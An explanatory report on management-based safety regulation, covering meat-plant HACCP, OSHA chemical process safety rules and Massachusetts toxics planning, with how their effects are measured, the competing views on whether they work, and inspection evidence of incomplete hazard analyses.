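# Does Management-Based Regulation Improve Safety? The Evidence and What It Implies for AI Safety Rules

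## What management-based regulation requires and how its effects are measured

Management-based regulation requires firms to study the risks their operations create, write plans and procedures to control those risks, and keep records of what they do. It lets firms choose their equipment and does not require them to reach a particular result. Governments have applied it to meat and chemical plants, mines and railways, on the theory that a firm knows its own operations better than an inspector can. Laws that require AI developers to write and follow their own safety procedures take the same form.

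Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, listed several terms that earlier scholars had used for much the same approach, including "enforced self-regulation", "mandated self-regulation" and "systems-based" standards. They also noted that agencies in different fields seem to have arrived at the approach independently, with little study of how it works in general.

### Planning, action and output

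Coglianese and Lazer sort rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the government intervenes. A firm plans, acts and then produces outputs, including unwanted ones such as pollution and injuries. A technology standard intervenes at the acting stage, for example by requiring a particular type of valve on every storage tank. A performance standard intervenes at the output stage. It might cap workers' exposure to a hazardous chemical and let the employer choose how to meet the cap, such as by ventilation or substitution. A management-based rule intervenes at the planning stage, for example by requiring a meat plant to work out where bacteria could enter its product and write down how it will keep them out.

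A management-based rule usually lists what an acceptable plan must contain: the hazards, the steps to reduce them, procedures for monitoring and for correcting problems, staff training, and a way to judge whether the plan works. Rules differ a good deal in how much detail they add to that list, whether a regulator must approve the plan in advance, and whether the firm must carry it out. The duty to carry out the plan matters most for what follows, because a law can require a firm to write a plan without requiring it to act on the plan.

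The boundaries between these types of regulation are not always clear. Coglianese and Lazer count a rule that makes firms publish their emissions as an elementary form of management-based regulation if its purpose is to make managers notice and change what their firm is doing, even though it looks like a consumer-information measure. Governments also combine the types, so a plant may have to write a plan and also meet a numerical limit.

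The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter in a 2018 study of safety rules for high-hazard industries, divides the field along two lines instead of one. One line separates means from ends: a rule either commands an action or commands a result. The other separates micro from macro, according to whether the rule targets one contributor to a problem or the whole problem. Crossing them gives four types:

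- Micro-means rules command a specific action, such as installing a certain valve or inspecting equipment at a fixed interval.
- Micro-ends rules command a specific result, such as keeping sulphur dioxide emissions below a limit.
- Macro-means rules command a way of managing the whole problem, such as analysing threats and running a safety management programme.
- Macro-ends rules command that the harm itself not happen. An employer's general duty to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards is one example, and liability for an oil spill works in a similar way.

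Management-based regulation is the macro-means type. It is prescriptive about management, so a firm must do the risk analysis even if it has found another way to be safe. The label "macro-means" is more accurate than the common description of these rules as the flexible opposite of "prescriptive" ones.

Professionals use regulatory terms inconsistently, which can mislead readers of the literature. The National Academies found that some call macro-means rules "performance-based", a term that others reserve for numerical limits. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) reproduced a recommendation for "performance-oriented standards" on the overall management of chemical production in the preamble to its 1992 chemical safety rule, *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents*, but the resulting rule sets no level of safety performance.

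### Hazard analysis in meat and poultry plants

US meat inspectors traditionally judged carcasses by sight and smell, which cannot detect bacteria. In the mid-1990s, the US Department of Agriculture's Food Safety and Inspection Service estimated that bacteria on meat and poultry caused as many as 4,000 deaths and 5 million illnesses a year. In response, the agency's *Pathogen Reduction; Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems* (1996) required every federally inspected meat and poultry plant to adopt HACCP, a method of controlling a food process at the steps where control matters most.

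The codified version, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems* (2016), takes a plant through this sequence:

1. The plant draws a flow chart of each process and identifies the hazards "reasonably likely to occur". These are the hazards that a prudent plant would control because they have happened before or because there is a reasonable possibility that they will.
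2. It identifies the critical control points, meaning steps such as cooking or chilling at which it can prevent a hazard, eliminate it or reduce it to an acceptable level.
3. It sets a critical limit for each of these points, for instance a minimum cooking temperature.
4. It decides how, and how often, it will monitor each point. Staff record the actual readings at the time they take them, and sign or initial each entry.
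5. It writes down what staff will do when a reading breaks the limit. They must find and remove the cause, bring the step back under control, prevent a repeat and keep unsafe product off the market.
6. It checks that the plan works and that staff are following it.

The last step consists of validation, which tests whether the plan would control the hazard if everyone followed it, and verification, which checks whether they do follow it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Validation, Verification, Reassessment*, as in force in August 2026, requires a plant to test its limits and procedures repeatedly when it first adopts the plan. Afterwards, the plant must calibrate instruments, observe the monitoring and review the records. It must also reassess the plan every year and whenever a relevant change occurs, such as a new supplier or processing method. The plant does this testing itself, so a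 plan can meet these requirements without any outside evidence that it reduces contamination.

HACCP requires firms to carry out their plans as well as write them. A senior plant official signs the plan, which commits the plant to implementing it. Coglianese and Lazer point out that the government does not have to approve the plan beforehand. However, inspectors may read all the records, take their own measurements and collect samples. They can find the system inadequate if staff are not performing the tasks in the plan, and if a plant fails to operate by the rule, its product can be legally "adulterated".

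The 1996 rule that required HACCP also required written sanitation procedures in every plant, made slaughter plants test regularly for *E. coli*, and set maximum levels of *Salmonella* contamination for slaughter plants and makers of raw ground meat. The *Salmonella* limits, which are performance standards, took effect on the same day as HACCP for each size of plant, and plants had to set their critical limits to meet them. A fall in *Salmonella* after that day could therefore come from the planning, the numerical limit, or both.

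### Process safety management in chemical plants

OSHA's chemical rule was a response to disasters. A gas leak at Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, and the agency's review of American plants found that its existing standards dealt mostly with routine exposure and equipment and did little about large accidental releases. More accidents followed in the United States, including an October 1989 explosion at a Phillips 66 plant that killed 24 people. The agency had also concluded that detailed equipment rules could "freeze technology" and weaken employers' own efforts. Congress ordered a chemical process safety standard in 1990 and listed 14 elements it had to contain.

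The resulting Process Safety Management (PSM) standard applies to sites that hold more than a threshold quantity of a listed chemical, such as 1,500 pounds of chlorine or 10,000 pounds of anhydrous ammonia. It also covers sites with large stocks of flammable gases or liquids. The text in force, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, requires employers to compile what they know about the chemicals, the process and the equipment before they do any analysis. This includes the safe upper and lower limits for temperature, pressure and flow.

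A team then carries out a process hazard analysis. At least one member must know that process, and the team must use a recognised method or an equivalent. The simplest is "what-if" questioning. Fault tree analysis is more formal and works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The team must consider earlier near-disasters at the site, human error, and what would happen if the safeguards failed. The employer must resolve the team's recommendations promptly, document how it did so, and redo or confirm the analysis at least every five years.

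Most of the remaining duties concern daily work. The employer must write operating procedures for start-up, normal running and emergency shutdown, and certify every year that they are current. It must train operators and retrain them at least every three years. It must inspect tanks, pipes, alarms and pumps, and correct deficiencies before further use, or in a timely manner if it has taken steps to keep the process safe in the meantime. Before changing a chemical, machine or procedure, it must assess how the change would affect safety. Within 48 hours, it must begin investigating any incident that caused or could reasonably have caused a catastrophic release. It must also audit its own compliance every three years.

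This list is far longer than the one for meat plants, but the standard has no equivalent of the *Salmonella* limit, such as a maximum rate of leaks or accidents. The US Environmental Protection Agency runs a companion rule, the Risk Management Program (RMP), to protect the public around chemical sites. Its requirements overlap so much with OSHA's that a firm can satisfy both with one management system.

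### Toxics planning in Massachusetts

Massachusetts passed its Toxics Use Reduction Act in 1989. According to the state Department of Environmental Protection's page *Toxics Use Reduction Program*, the act covers companies in listed industries that have ten or more full-time workers and use listed chemicals above a threshold. The threshold is usually 25,000 pounds a year for a chemical the company manufactures or processes and 10,000 pounds for one it uses in another way. It is much lower for the most hazardous substances.

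A covered company must write a plan and renew it every two years. The Massachusetts General Court's *Toxics use reduction plans*, the section of the act that sets out the plan's contents, requires a statement of company policy and an analysis of how much of each toxic substance each production unit uses, how much becomes waste or emissions, and which technologies, procedures or training could reduce those amounts. For each measure the company intends to adopt, the plan must give the expected cost and savings and a schedule. Six months before the deadline, the company must tell its employees about the planning and invite their suggestions.

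A state-certified toxics use reduction planner, who may be an outside consultant or a company employee, must then certify the plan. The plan stays on the premises, where state inspectors, but not the public, can read it. The state receives a summary, which is public.

MassDEP's *Toxics Use Reduction Plan and Plan Update Guidance* (2024) states that the decision to adopt an option is "solely up to the facility", and that no company has a duty to reduce its use of any chemical. The state can fine a company for failing to plan, but not for failing to carry out its plan. This makes the act an unusually clean test of whether planning alone changes what companies do. If the act reduced toxic releases, it did so because managers learned something from planning, or felt some pressure from it, and chose to make changes.

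### From document to harm

All three rules rely on the same chain of events. The firm writes a document, the document changes the firm's practices, those changes reduce a measurable hazard, and people suffer less harm. The hazard is a proxy outcome, which means it stands in for the harm the government wants to reduce.

| Rule | Document | Practice | Proxy outcome | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACCP | Hazard analysis and plan | Workers check temperatures and hold back suspect meat | Share of samples with *Salmonella* | Illness and death from contaminated food |
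| PSM | Process hazard analysis and operating procedures | Crews repair worn pipes and follow shutdown steps | Small leaks and near misses | Deaths and injuries from fires, explosions and toxic releases |
| Massachusetts act | Certified reduction plan | The plant replaces a solvent or wastes less of it | Pounds of toxic chemicals used or released | Disease and environmental damage |

A study may measure any one of these stages, and much confusion comes from treating a result at one stage as a result at another. A count of complete hazard analyses measures only documents, so it cannot detect paper compliance, in which a firm produces the documents but works as before. Observing workers would detect it, but workers can follow a procedure closely without improving safety if the procedure does not control the hazard.

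A proxy can also improve without a matching reduction in harm. Cleaner carcasses will not prevent much illness if people catch the same infection from other foods, or if the meat is contaminated again in kitchens. A plant can release many fewer pounds of chemicals and still do as much damage if it cuts only the less harmful ones. Researchers still use proxies because deaths at a single plant are a very poor measure of its safety. Most chemical plants go years without a fatal explosion, whatever their safety practices.

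Evidence from several stages is more informative than the same amount of evidence from one stage. For example, if illness falls after a food safety rule takes effect but plants have not changed how they work, the rule probably did not cause the decline.

### Separating the rule's effect from everything else

The effect of a rule is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the second quantity, called the counterfactual. The simplest way to evaluate a rule is to compare outcomes before and after it, but this measures the rule's effect only if nothing else would have changed.

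Something other than the regulation nearly always changes too. Releases of a toxic chemical can fall because a recession cuts production, a cheaper substitute comes on the market or another law takes effect. Reported releases can also fall because plants change how they estimate them. Coglianese and Lazer warned that the early before-and-after figures they had collected for all three programmes did not control for any of these factors. They noted that many New England states without a law comparable to Massachusetts's also cut toxic emissions faster than the national average.

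The timing of safety rules also biases before-and-after comparisons. Governments tend to act after a run of disasters, and an exceptionally bad period is likely to be followed by a more ordinary one even without a new rule. OSHA's preamble lists four major American accidents between October 1989 and May 1991, which together killed 51 people. If a comparison used those months as its baseline, almost any rule that followed would look more effective than it was.

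Difference-in-differences is the standard improvement. The researcher finds a group that the rule does not cover, measures the change in both groups over the same period, and subtracts one change from the other. Take an invented example. Some states adopt a planning law, and toxic releases there fall from 100 to 60, on an index that starts at 100. In states without the law, releases fall over the same years from 100 to 75. The before-and-after estimate for the law is a fall of 40 points. But the other states managed a fall of 25 with no law, so the estimated effect is

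(60 − 100) − (75 − 100) = −40 + 25 = −15.

Based on the other states, releases in the states that adopted the law would have ended at 75 without it. They ended at 60, so the law accounts for 15 points of the 40-point drop.

That step assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the law, releases in the two groups would have changed by the same amount. The groups can start at different levels or differ in other fixed ways, because the subtraction removes those differences, but it does not remove a difference in trends.

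Researchers cannot prove the assumption, because no one can observe what would have happened without the law, but they can check earlier years for signs that it is wrong. Suppose that just before the law, releases fell from 120 to 100 in the states that later adopted it and from 110 to 100 in the others. The adopting states were already improving by 10 points more. If that difference would have continued anyway, the law accounts for only 5 of the 15 points. This is a realistic worry, because such a law may be easier to pass in a state whose industry is already cleaning up.

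When the groups start from different levels, the estimated effect also depends on whether changes are measured in absolute or percentage terms. Suppose releases fall from 200 to 140 in states with the law and from 100 to 75 elsewhere. In absolute terms, the declines are 60 and 25, so the law appears to have removed 35. In percentage terms, they are 30% and 25%. A 25% decline would have brought the states with the law to 150, so the law appears to have removed 10. Both calculations are correct, but the first takes "the same trend" to mean an equal absolute decline, and the second takes it to mean an equal percentage decline.

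The estimate can be wrong even when the trends are parallel. Firms may act before the rule takes effect, which lowers the "before" figure and hides part of the benefit. A company with plants on both sides of a state line may apply what it learned at its regulated plants to its unregulated ones, so the comparison group receives some of the treatment.

How well the method works depends on whom a rule leaves out. The Massachusetts act is the easiest of the three to study because plants in every state report their releases to a federal database, the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), so other states can serve as the comparison. But the figures on how much of a chemical each plant *uses*, which is what the act is named for, come from a separate Massachusetts form that plants elsewhere do not file. Reporting thresholds can also distort the results. A plant whose use drops from 10,500 pounds to 9,500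 may stop filing for that chemical, and a researcher who treats the missing record as zero will count a 1,000-pound cut as a 10,500-pound one.

HACCP became compulsory nationwide, so none of the plants it covers can serve as a permanent comparison group. It took effect in January 1998 for plants with 500 or more employees, in January 1999 for those with 10 to 499, and in January 2000 for the smallest. This gives researchers a year or two in which to compare large plants under the rule with smaller ones not yet covered, provided that both would otherwise have followed the same trend. The staging does not help separate the effect of the planning from that of the *Salmonella* limits, because both were introduced on the same timetable.

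For PSM, the natural comparison is between covered sites and sites that hold slightly less than the threshold quantity of a chemical. But employers can choose to stay below the threshold, and guidance attached to the standard suggests that small businesses consider reducing their stocks to do so, since keeping less of a chemical on site reduces the risk. A site that does this has become safer because of the rule, but it appears in the data as a site the rule does not cover.

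## Three views on whether such rules work

Writers on regulation hold three main views of management-based rules. Optimists argue that firms know their own hazards best and will find better ways to control them once a law makes them look. Sceptics expect firms to produce documents and avoid expensive fixes. Others think the rules can help, but only alongside measured outcomes, specific requirements and inspectors who can judge a plan. Few writers hold any of these views without qualification, and some of the best arguments against management-based regulation come from people who recommend it.

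### What firms know

Coglianese and Lazer begin with the information that plant managers have and regulators lack. Managers know the weak points of their staff and equipment, how a particular step could go wrong, and how a new machine would affect the cost and speed of production. They are also on site when conditions change. A regulator could learn this only at great expense and one site at a time, and OSHA's chemical rule covered more than 25,000 facilities when Coglianese and Lazer wrote.

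A rule that lets a firm choose its own controls uses this knowledge. It should cost less than a uniform requirement, and it allows methods that no regulator has thought of. Staff may also follow rules more willingly when their own organisation wrote them.

These advantages do not make management-based regulation the best choice everywhere. Coglianese and Lazer argue that the case for it is strong when two conditions hold together:

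- The government cannot cheaply measure the harm a firm causes, or anything that closely tracks that harm. If it could, a performance standard would usually be better, because each firm could find its own cheapest way to meet the limit and the government would only have to check the result.
- Firms differ too much for one technology to suit them all, or their technology changes too fast. If plants were alike and stable, the regulator could identify a good method once and require it everywhere.

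Food plants seem to meet both conditions. Laboratory tests for bacteria take time, and plants must sometimes ship perishable food before the results arrive. Contamination also varies within a single lot, so one clean sample is weak evidence that the rest is safe. Plants also differ from one another. The US Food and Drug Administration reported that even in the narrow fruit juice industry, no two processors had the same supplies, methods or premises. Chemical plants differ even more, and no laboratory test can show whether a site handles its chemicals safely.

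Both conditions concern the weaknesses of the alternatives, so a management-based rule can be the best option available and still achieve very little. Coglianese and Lazer accept this, and add that the features of an industry that keep technology and performance standards from working may also make it hard for the government to tell what good management is.

### Fixes that firms do not look for

Firms may need a law to make them use what they know, partly because most of the benefit of safety goes to other people. Coglianese and Lazer also argue that firms overlook changes that would pay for themselves.

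*Bolstering Private-Sector Environmental Management* (Coglianese and Nash, 2001) describes an example of the kind of discovery that optimists hope for. After the US Environmental Protection Agency sued Louisiana-Pacific, a maker of building products, over illegal air pollution, the company set up a management system in which teams of hourly workers wrote procedures for the jobs that affected its permits. Under the new procedures, a plant in Hines, Oregon, turned wood shavings that the company had been paying to throw away into fibreboard that it could sell. However, the lawsuit prompted these changes, and no planning law applied.

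Coglianese and Nash also raise the objection that if extra money were easy to find, managers would presumably have found it already. The answer in Coglianese and Lazer's article is that looking for it also costs money and may turn up nothing.

An invented plant shows how this works. A study of its solvent use would cost $50,000 and has a one-in-five chance of finding a change that saves the plant $200,000, after the cost of making the change. The expected saving is 0.2 × $200,000 = $40,000. That is less than the cost of the study, so a manager who cares only about profit will not commission it. But suppose the same change would also spare the plant's neighbours $300,000 of harm. Counting everyone, the study is worth

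0.2 × ($200,000 + $300,000) − $50,000 = $50,000.

A law that forces the plant to do the study therefore benefits the public, even though it costs the plant $10,000 on average. Coglianese and Lazer say such a case is not truly "win-win", since the search costs the firm more than it can expect to save.

Coglianese and Lazer also mention the possibility that the firm itself gains. Managers may stop looking for improvements once things run well enough, even when looking further would be profitable. A legal duty to plan would then direct their attention to savings they had neglected. Coglianese and Lazer leave this idea to future research, and their formal model assumes a firm that calculates its interests correctly.

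### Enforcing the plan, the follow-through or both

The model has two stages. The firm first decides whether to plan, without knowing what planning will reveal. If it plans, it then decides whether to carry out what it found. Four quantities determine these choices:

- *C* is the cost of planning.
- *M* is the firm's payoff from carrying out the plan, which may be negative. The firm learns it only after planning, so its first decision depends on the expected value, E(*M*).
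- *P*₁ is the expected penalty for not planning, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.
- *P*₂ is the expected penalty for planning and then not carrying out the plan.

A firm that cares only about money will plan if E(*M*) − *C* is greater than −*P*₁. Once it has planned, it will act if *M* is greater than −*P*₂.

For the invented plant, E(*M*) − *C* is $40,000 − $50,000, or −$10,000. Any expected penalty above $10,000 will make the plant do the study. A $40,000 fine with a 50% chance of detection is enough, because the expected penalty is $20,000. If the study finds the profitable change, the plant will make it without further pressure, so *P*₂ can be zero. Coglianese and Lazer see the Massachusetts act as built on this theory.

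Suppose there is also a one-in-five chance that the study instead finds a change that would cost the plant $150,000 and spare its neighbours $500,000 of harm. If the law requires only planning, the plant will record the change but not make it. To get the plant to make the change, the expected penalty for not doing so, *P*₂, must exceed $150,000. If inspectors notice one neglected measure in four, the fine must be more than $600,000.

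Enforcing the second stage also makes the plant less willing to complete the first. Studying its solvents might now require the plant to spend $150,000, so the value it expects from the study falls by 0.2 × $150,000 = $30,000. Its expected loss from planning grows from $10,000 to $40,000, and the $20,000 expected penalty is no longer enough to make it plan. A regulator that begins to enforce implementation must therefore also enforce planning more strictly.

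A regulator that enforces only implementation can do harm. Suppose the profitable change would save $300,000 instead of $200,000. With no regulation, the plant expects to gain $60,000 from a study that costs $50,000, so it does the study. If the government forces the plant to make whatever changes the study identifies, the expected gain drops to $30,000, which is less than the study costs, and the plant stops looking. The public then gets neither the profitable change nor the costly one.

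Coglianese and Lazer derive four cases, according to whether planning and acting on the plan would each pay the firm without a law.

| Planning pays the firm | Acting on the plan pays the firm | What the government must enforce | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing | The European Union's voluntary environmental management scheme |
| No | Yes | Planning | The Massachusetts act |
| Yes | No | Implementation, with enough openness to stop firms hiding what they found | A firm that starts an environmental programme to save money and finds that the remaining improvements cost more than they save |
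| No | No | Planning and implementation | HACCP |

They think the last case is probably the most common. Food companies have some reason to avoid making people ill, but they do not bear the full cost of contamination because illnesses are hard to trace to a particular plant.

What inspectors need to check also differs between the cases. If firms will act on whatever they find, it may be enough to check that a firm made a serious effort, for instance by hiring people with the right training. If not, inspectors must judge whether the plan follows from the evidence and whether the firm is carrying it out, or firms will write the plans that are cheapest to implement.

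### Plans that leave out the expensive hazards

The calculations above assume that a firm that discovers a costly problem will put it in the plan. But the firm writes the plan and can leave the problem out.

Sharlene Lassiter, a critic of HACCP whose 1997 article Coglianese and Lazer cite, warned that firms have little reason not to falsify their records, especially if the law does not protect whistleblowers. HACCP is vulnerable to falsification because an inspector cannot watch every cooking temperature and must often rely on the plant's own log. A plant that keeps an honest log could be penalized for the readings that broke the limit.

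Firms can also conceal hazards without writing anything false. Coglianese and Lazer point out that a company may see little benefit in listing a hazard that inspectors are unlikely to notice, particularly if it would be expensive to fix. Under management-based regulation, the government relies on firms because they can see dangers that inspectors cannot, but those are also the dangers that firms can most easily hide.

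The invented plant shows how large the problem could be. Suppose the fine for leaving a hazard uncontrolled is $800,000. If the hazard is in the plan, inspectors have a one-in-four chance of noticing that the plant hasn't controlled it. The expected penalty is $200,000, so the plant spends the $150,000. If the hazard is missing from the plan, inspectors might have only a one-in-fifty chance of discovering it. The expected penalty falls to $16,000, so the plant can expect to save money by leaving the hazard out. To remove that incentive, the fine would have to exceed $7.5 million.

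These figures overstate the temptation in some settings. A chemical company would lose its own plant in an explosion, so it has reason to control the hazard even without inspectors. Employees may also report what managers hide. Coglianese and Lazer suggest protecting whistleblowers, punishing the falsification of data and having an independent party take some of the measurements. These measures raise the chance of discovery, but they also require the government to find out more for itself, which reduces the savings that made the approach attractive.

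### Compliance as ritual

Other sceptics describe how such rules can fail even when companies are honest. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied how American employers responded to civil rights legislation. *Organizations and Law*, an episode of the podcast Talking About Organizations, summarises a 1992 article in which she noted that the Civil Rights Act banned discrimination without clearly defining it. Employers had to work out what the law meant and measure whether they were complying.

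In *Working Law*, Edelman (2016) developed this into a theory of symbolic compliance. Organisations respond to a vague law by adopting policies and procedures that look like compliance. Other organisations copy them, and courts come to accept them as evidence that an employer has obeyed the law. The organisations that the law is supposed to control then help determine what it means, and inequality at work may hardly change.

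Edelman identifies three causes of symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, the lack of clear outcome measures, and intermediaries who interpret the law for organisations. All three have counterparts in management-based regulation. The Massachusetts act requires companies to evaluate "appropriate" technologies, and a company and an inspector could easily disagree about what that word means. Consultants and certifiers interpret the rules for firms that pay them. The lack of a good outcome measure is one of Coglianese and Lazer's two conditions for using management-based regulation. If Edelman's theory applies to safety, management-based regulation is therefore most attractive where symbolic compliance is most likely.

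Edelman's theory may not fully apply to safety regulation. Its evidence comes from employment discrimination, where people dispute what counts as a violation, whereas everyone can recognise an explosion. But regulators often have to decide whether a hazard analysis is good enough when there has been no accident, and the theory fits that decision well.

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, made a related argument about inspection. Governments and companies increasingly rely on audits of internal control systems, but Power (1999) argued in *The Audit Society* that they expect more from these audits than they can deliver, and that organisations can suffer when they reshape their work to make it auditable. For a safety rule, the danger is that staff put their effort into whatever leaves a good record. Power does not regard this as inevitable, and concluded in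 *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019) that auditing can also add value.

The most direct evidence of ritual in safety management comes from Australian mines. Gunningham and Sinclair (2009), in *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation*, interviewed 151 managers and workers at 13 mines belonging to two companies. At one mine, workers had to complete a written safety analysis card at the start of each shift and before each new job. Miners readily admitted that they often filled in a week's worth of cards at home ahead of time, so an auditor who counted cards could have found perfect compliance. They also said that managers had not set aside time for the cards and became angry when someone stopped work to complete one.

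One of the companies, which Gunningham and Sinclair call Minerals Inc, had imposed the same demanding safety standards on all its mines and audited them regularly. Yet when the researchers ranked five of its mines on injuries and audit results, the worst performed twice as badly as the best. At the three lowest-ranked mines, workers deeply distrusted managers. They were less likely to report incidents because they feared punishment, and some thought the procedures existed mainly to protect management. First-line supervisors, promoted from the crews, felt torn between their former workmates and their employer. Many middle managers saw the system as extra paperwork that got in the way of production.

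Interviews like these are good evidence of how ritual happens, but 13 mines are too few to show how common it is. The link between mistrust and injuries could also run in either direction, because a bad accident gives workers a reason to distrust their managers. Minerals Inc's overall safety record improved after it introduced the standards, so the system may well have helped at the better mines.

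Gunningham and Sinclair do not reject the approach, because they think detailed central rules would work even worse for mines that vary so much. They argue that formal systems need trust and commitment on site, which closer surveillance can damage. The best mines gave crews more say. Miners usually resist programmes that observe their work, which they see as a way to blame workers. One mine avoided this by involving a respected group of miners from the start, and the group came to see the programme as its own.

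Experience with Responsible Care, an environmental and safety programme that the main American chemical trade association requires of its members, also suggests that commitment matters. Some managers told researchers it was mainly a paperwork exercise, while others said it had made them rethink almost every part of the business. Coglianese and Nash concluded that nobody yet knew whether management systems improve performance or whether committed managers would do well with or without them. If commitment is what improves performance, a law requiring management systems may produce only more paperwork.

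### The conditional view

The fullest statement of the third view is the Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), the National Academies study that sorted rules into micro and macro types. Its 14-member committee, which included Coglianese, studied pipeline regulation in the United States and Canada and offshore oil regulation in the United States, Norway and Britain. The committee concluded that the value of management-based rules depends on the problem, on what the firms can do, and on whether the regulator can motivate the firms and enforce the rules.

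Regulators in all four countries combined management-based rules with more specific ones. The committee thinks this makes sense because the two cover different risks. If engineers understand a hazard and know a reliable way to control it, the government can require that control. Management-based rules are for the remaining risks, including those unique to one site and those that arise when several small failures combine. The sociologist Charles Perrow called accidents caused by such combinations "normal accidents", because complex systems always contain small failures and will occasionally produce a combination that defeats the safety devices.

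Specific rules can also fail when used alone. Before the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, American offshore regulation consisted largely of narrow technical requirements. Investigators criticised it for encouraging operators to work through a checklist and for neglecting risks from interactions between people and equipment. The government responded by requiring offshore operators to set up safety and environmental management systems, while keeping many of the older rules.

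Combining rules can also cause problems. A specific requirement may prevent a firm from adopting a better method it found while planning. The threat of a lawsuit may make a firm plan more carefully, or it may lead the firm to write less ambitious plans in case they are used against it in court. Heavy penalties for breaking its own plan can also make a firm plan less ambitiously, much as Coglianese and Lazer's model would predict.

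The committee stresses inspectors' skills. When Britain and Norway made management-based regulation central to their offshore systems, they replaced checklist inspectors with engineers and other specialists. These staff review an operator's plan, suggest improvements and visit the site to check whether the operator is following the plan. Operators must persuade the regulator that the plan will work, an arrangement known as a "safety case".

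American pipeline regulation shows how much inspections can differ. For local gas networks, the federal agency gave state inspectors an 11-page form with about 50 questions, mostly yes-or-no. One question is whether the written procedures contain a method for ranking threats. An inspector can answer yes without knowing whether the method is any good. For its own audits of interstate gas pipelines, the agency wrote a 132-page manual that tells auditors to check, among other things, whether the operator considered how threats interact and whether its data are accurate. The committee could not say whether the longer version worked better. But Carrigan, Febrizio and Shapiro (2020), in *Regulating Agencies*, also conclude from the research on regulation that management-based rules work best when the regulator can evaluate a firm's plans.

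Firms also need the skills to write their own plans. Small pipeline operators told the committee that they lacked expertise in areas such as risk analysis, and they tended to prefer rules that specified exactly what to do. This complicates Coglianese and Lazer's condition about variety. Differences in equipment strengthen the case for letting each firm write its own plan, but that case is weaker when firms also differ in competence, because some will not be able to write a good one.

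Finally, the committee wants regulators to collect data on near misses, operator errors and other warning signs, even when disasters are too rare to count. It warns that these data may not reflect the risk of disaster closely enough to be a basis for legal limits, though they can help regulators and firms judge whether a safety programme is working. Meat regulators can set such limits because *Salmonella* is common enough to test for.

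The conditional view is sensible but hard to refute, because defenders of a failed management-based rule can always say that the inspectors were too weak or the firms too small. Testing the view requires specifying the conditions in advance and comparing places that meet them with places that do not. The committee did not do this. It did not assess whether the North Sea countries were safer than the United States, and it knew of only one study, on pollution-prevention planning, that could support a causal link between management-based rules and better outcomes. *Summary Assessment*, the final chapter of the committee's National Academies report, acknowledges that claims about the merits of different types of regulation are too often anecdotal.

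### Where the views part

Proponents of all three views accept that a management-based rule could improve safety and that firms have reasons to cut corners. They disagree about how often such rules improve safety and how often firms cut corners, which is an empirical question.

The three views differ first on whether firms will do the work the rules require. Optimists expect firms to analyse their hazards reasonably seriously if the penalty for failing to do so is credible. Sceptics expect tidy documents that omit important hazards. Early federal reviews found incomplete hazard analyses in most of the American meat plants examined, which gives the sceptics some support. People who hold the conditional view expect better work where inspectors are more skilled.

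People also disagree about whether planning reduces harm when firms don't have to carry out their plans. The search-cost argument implies that it will, because some of the changes firms discover will save them money. If sceptics are right, plants under a planning law should improve no faster than similar plants elsewhere. Even a clear success would support only part of the optimists' case, because it would show that firms make changes that save them money, but not whether they fix hazards when doing so is expensive.

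When a rule seems to work, people who hold the three views still disagree about which part of it worked. If meat became cleaner after HACCP, an optimist can credit the planning, and a sceptic can credit the *Salmonella* limits that came with it. Someone who holds the conditional view would expect the parts to work better together than separately. To settle this, researchers would need cases in which only one part changed.

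Measured outcomes are central to the conditional view, so it matters whether the measures reflect actual harm. The Transportation Research Board itself warns that firms may game performance standards or, like schools teaching to the test, focus on the number the regulator measures. If that number improves but the harm does not fall, adding a numerical limit to a management-based rule has not solved the problem.

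The hardest question is whether these rules prevent rare disasters, because there are so few disasters to study. The theoretical case for management-based regulation is strong here, since the government cannot foresee every way a disaster might happen. Near misses are more frequent, but researchers usually learn about them only if workers report them. In Gunningham and Sinclair's study, workers who distrusted their managers took little interest in reporting near misses, so a dangerous mine could have fewer on record than a safe one.

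## Whether firms do the work the rules require

Government inspections supply most of the evidence on whether firms do what management-based rules require. Inspection records are hard to interpret because more thorough inspectors find more violations. A plant with a clean record may be following a good plan, or its inspector may have missed the faults in a bad one.

### Meat and poultry plants

GAO's *Meat and Poultry* (2002), a report by the investigative arm of the US Congress, contains the worst early figures on HACCP. In 2000 and 2001, the Food Safety and Inspection Service reviewed HACCP in depth at 47 plants and found significant violations at 44. At 42 of the 44, the plan lacked a complete hazard analysis, and at 35 it did not adequately identify the critical control points.

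Some of the omissions were basic. One plant based its hazard analysis on its staff's general knowledge and had no supporting documents. Another identified a biological hazard in incoming animals and listed government inspection as the control, although the rule makes the plant responsible for controlling hazards. At 15 of the 47 plants, the plan did not treat the pathogen that had prompted the review as a likely hazard.

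The agency chose these 47 plants, about 1% of the roughly 5,000 under the rule, because it already had serious concerns about them: 31 had failed two consecutive sets of *Salmonella* tests, 12 had tested positive for other dangerous bacteria, and 4 had other problems. The figure of 44 out of 47 is therefore not an estimate of how many American meat plants broke the rule. The reviews also cannot show that poor hazard analysis caused the contamination, because the agency did not review a comparison group of clean plants in the same way.

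The agency found similar problems, though, when it sent teams to randomly chosen plants to check how well its inspectors were working. In three districts, the teams found deficient plans that inspectors had failed to write up at 51 of 56 plants (91%). This estimate is shaky because the teams were supposed to sample at least 40 plants in each district, and the counts cover far fewer. Many of the deficiencies also concerned missing evidence for the hazard analysis, and a plant that cannot produce a study to justify its cooking temperature may still cook its meat properly.

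Inspectors' routine records were much more favorable, with no HACCP violations at 55% of plants in fiscal year 2001. Agency officials told GAO this surprised them, because HACCP has many requirements and inspectors visit every day. One official suggested that inspectors who found nothing for a whole year might not understand their responsibilities. The in-depth reviews support that suspicion. They found serious problems in how 43 plants were carrying out HACCP, and inspectors had recorded no violations at 10 of those plants in the previous 12 months.

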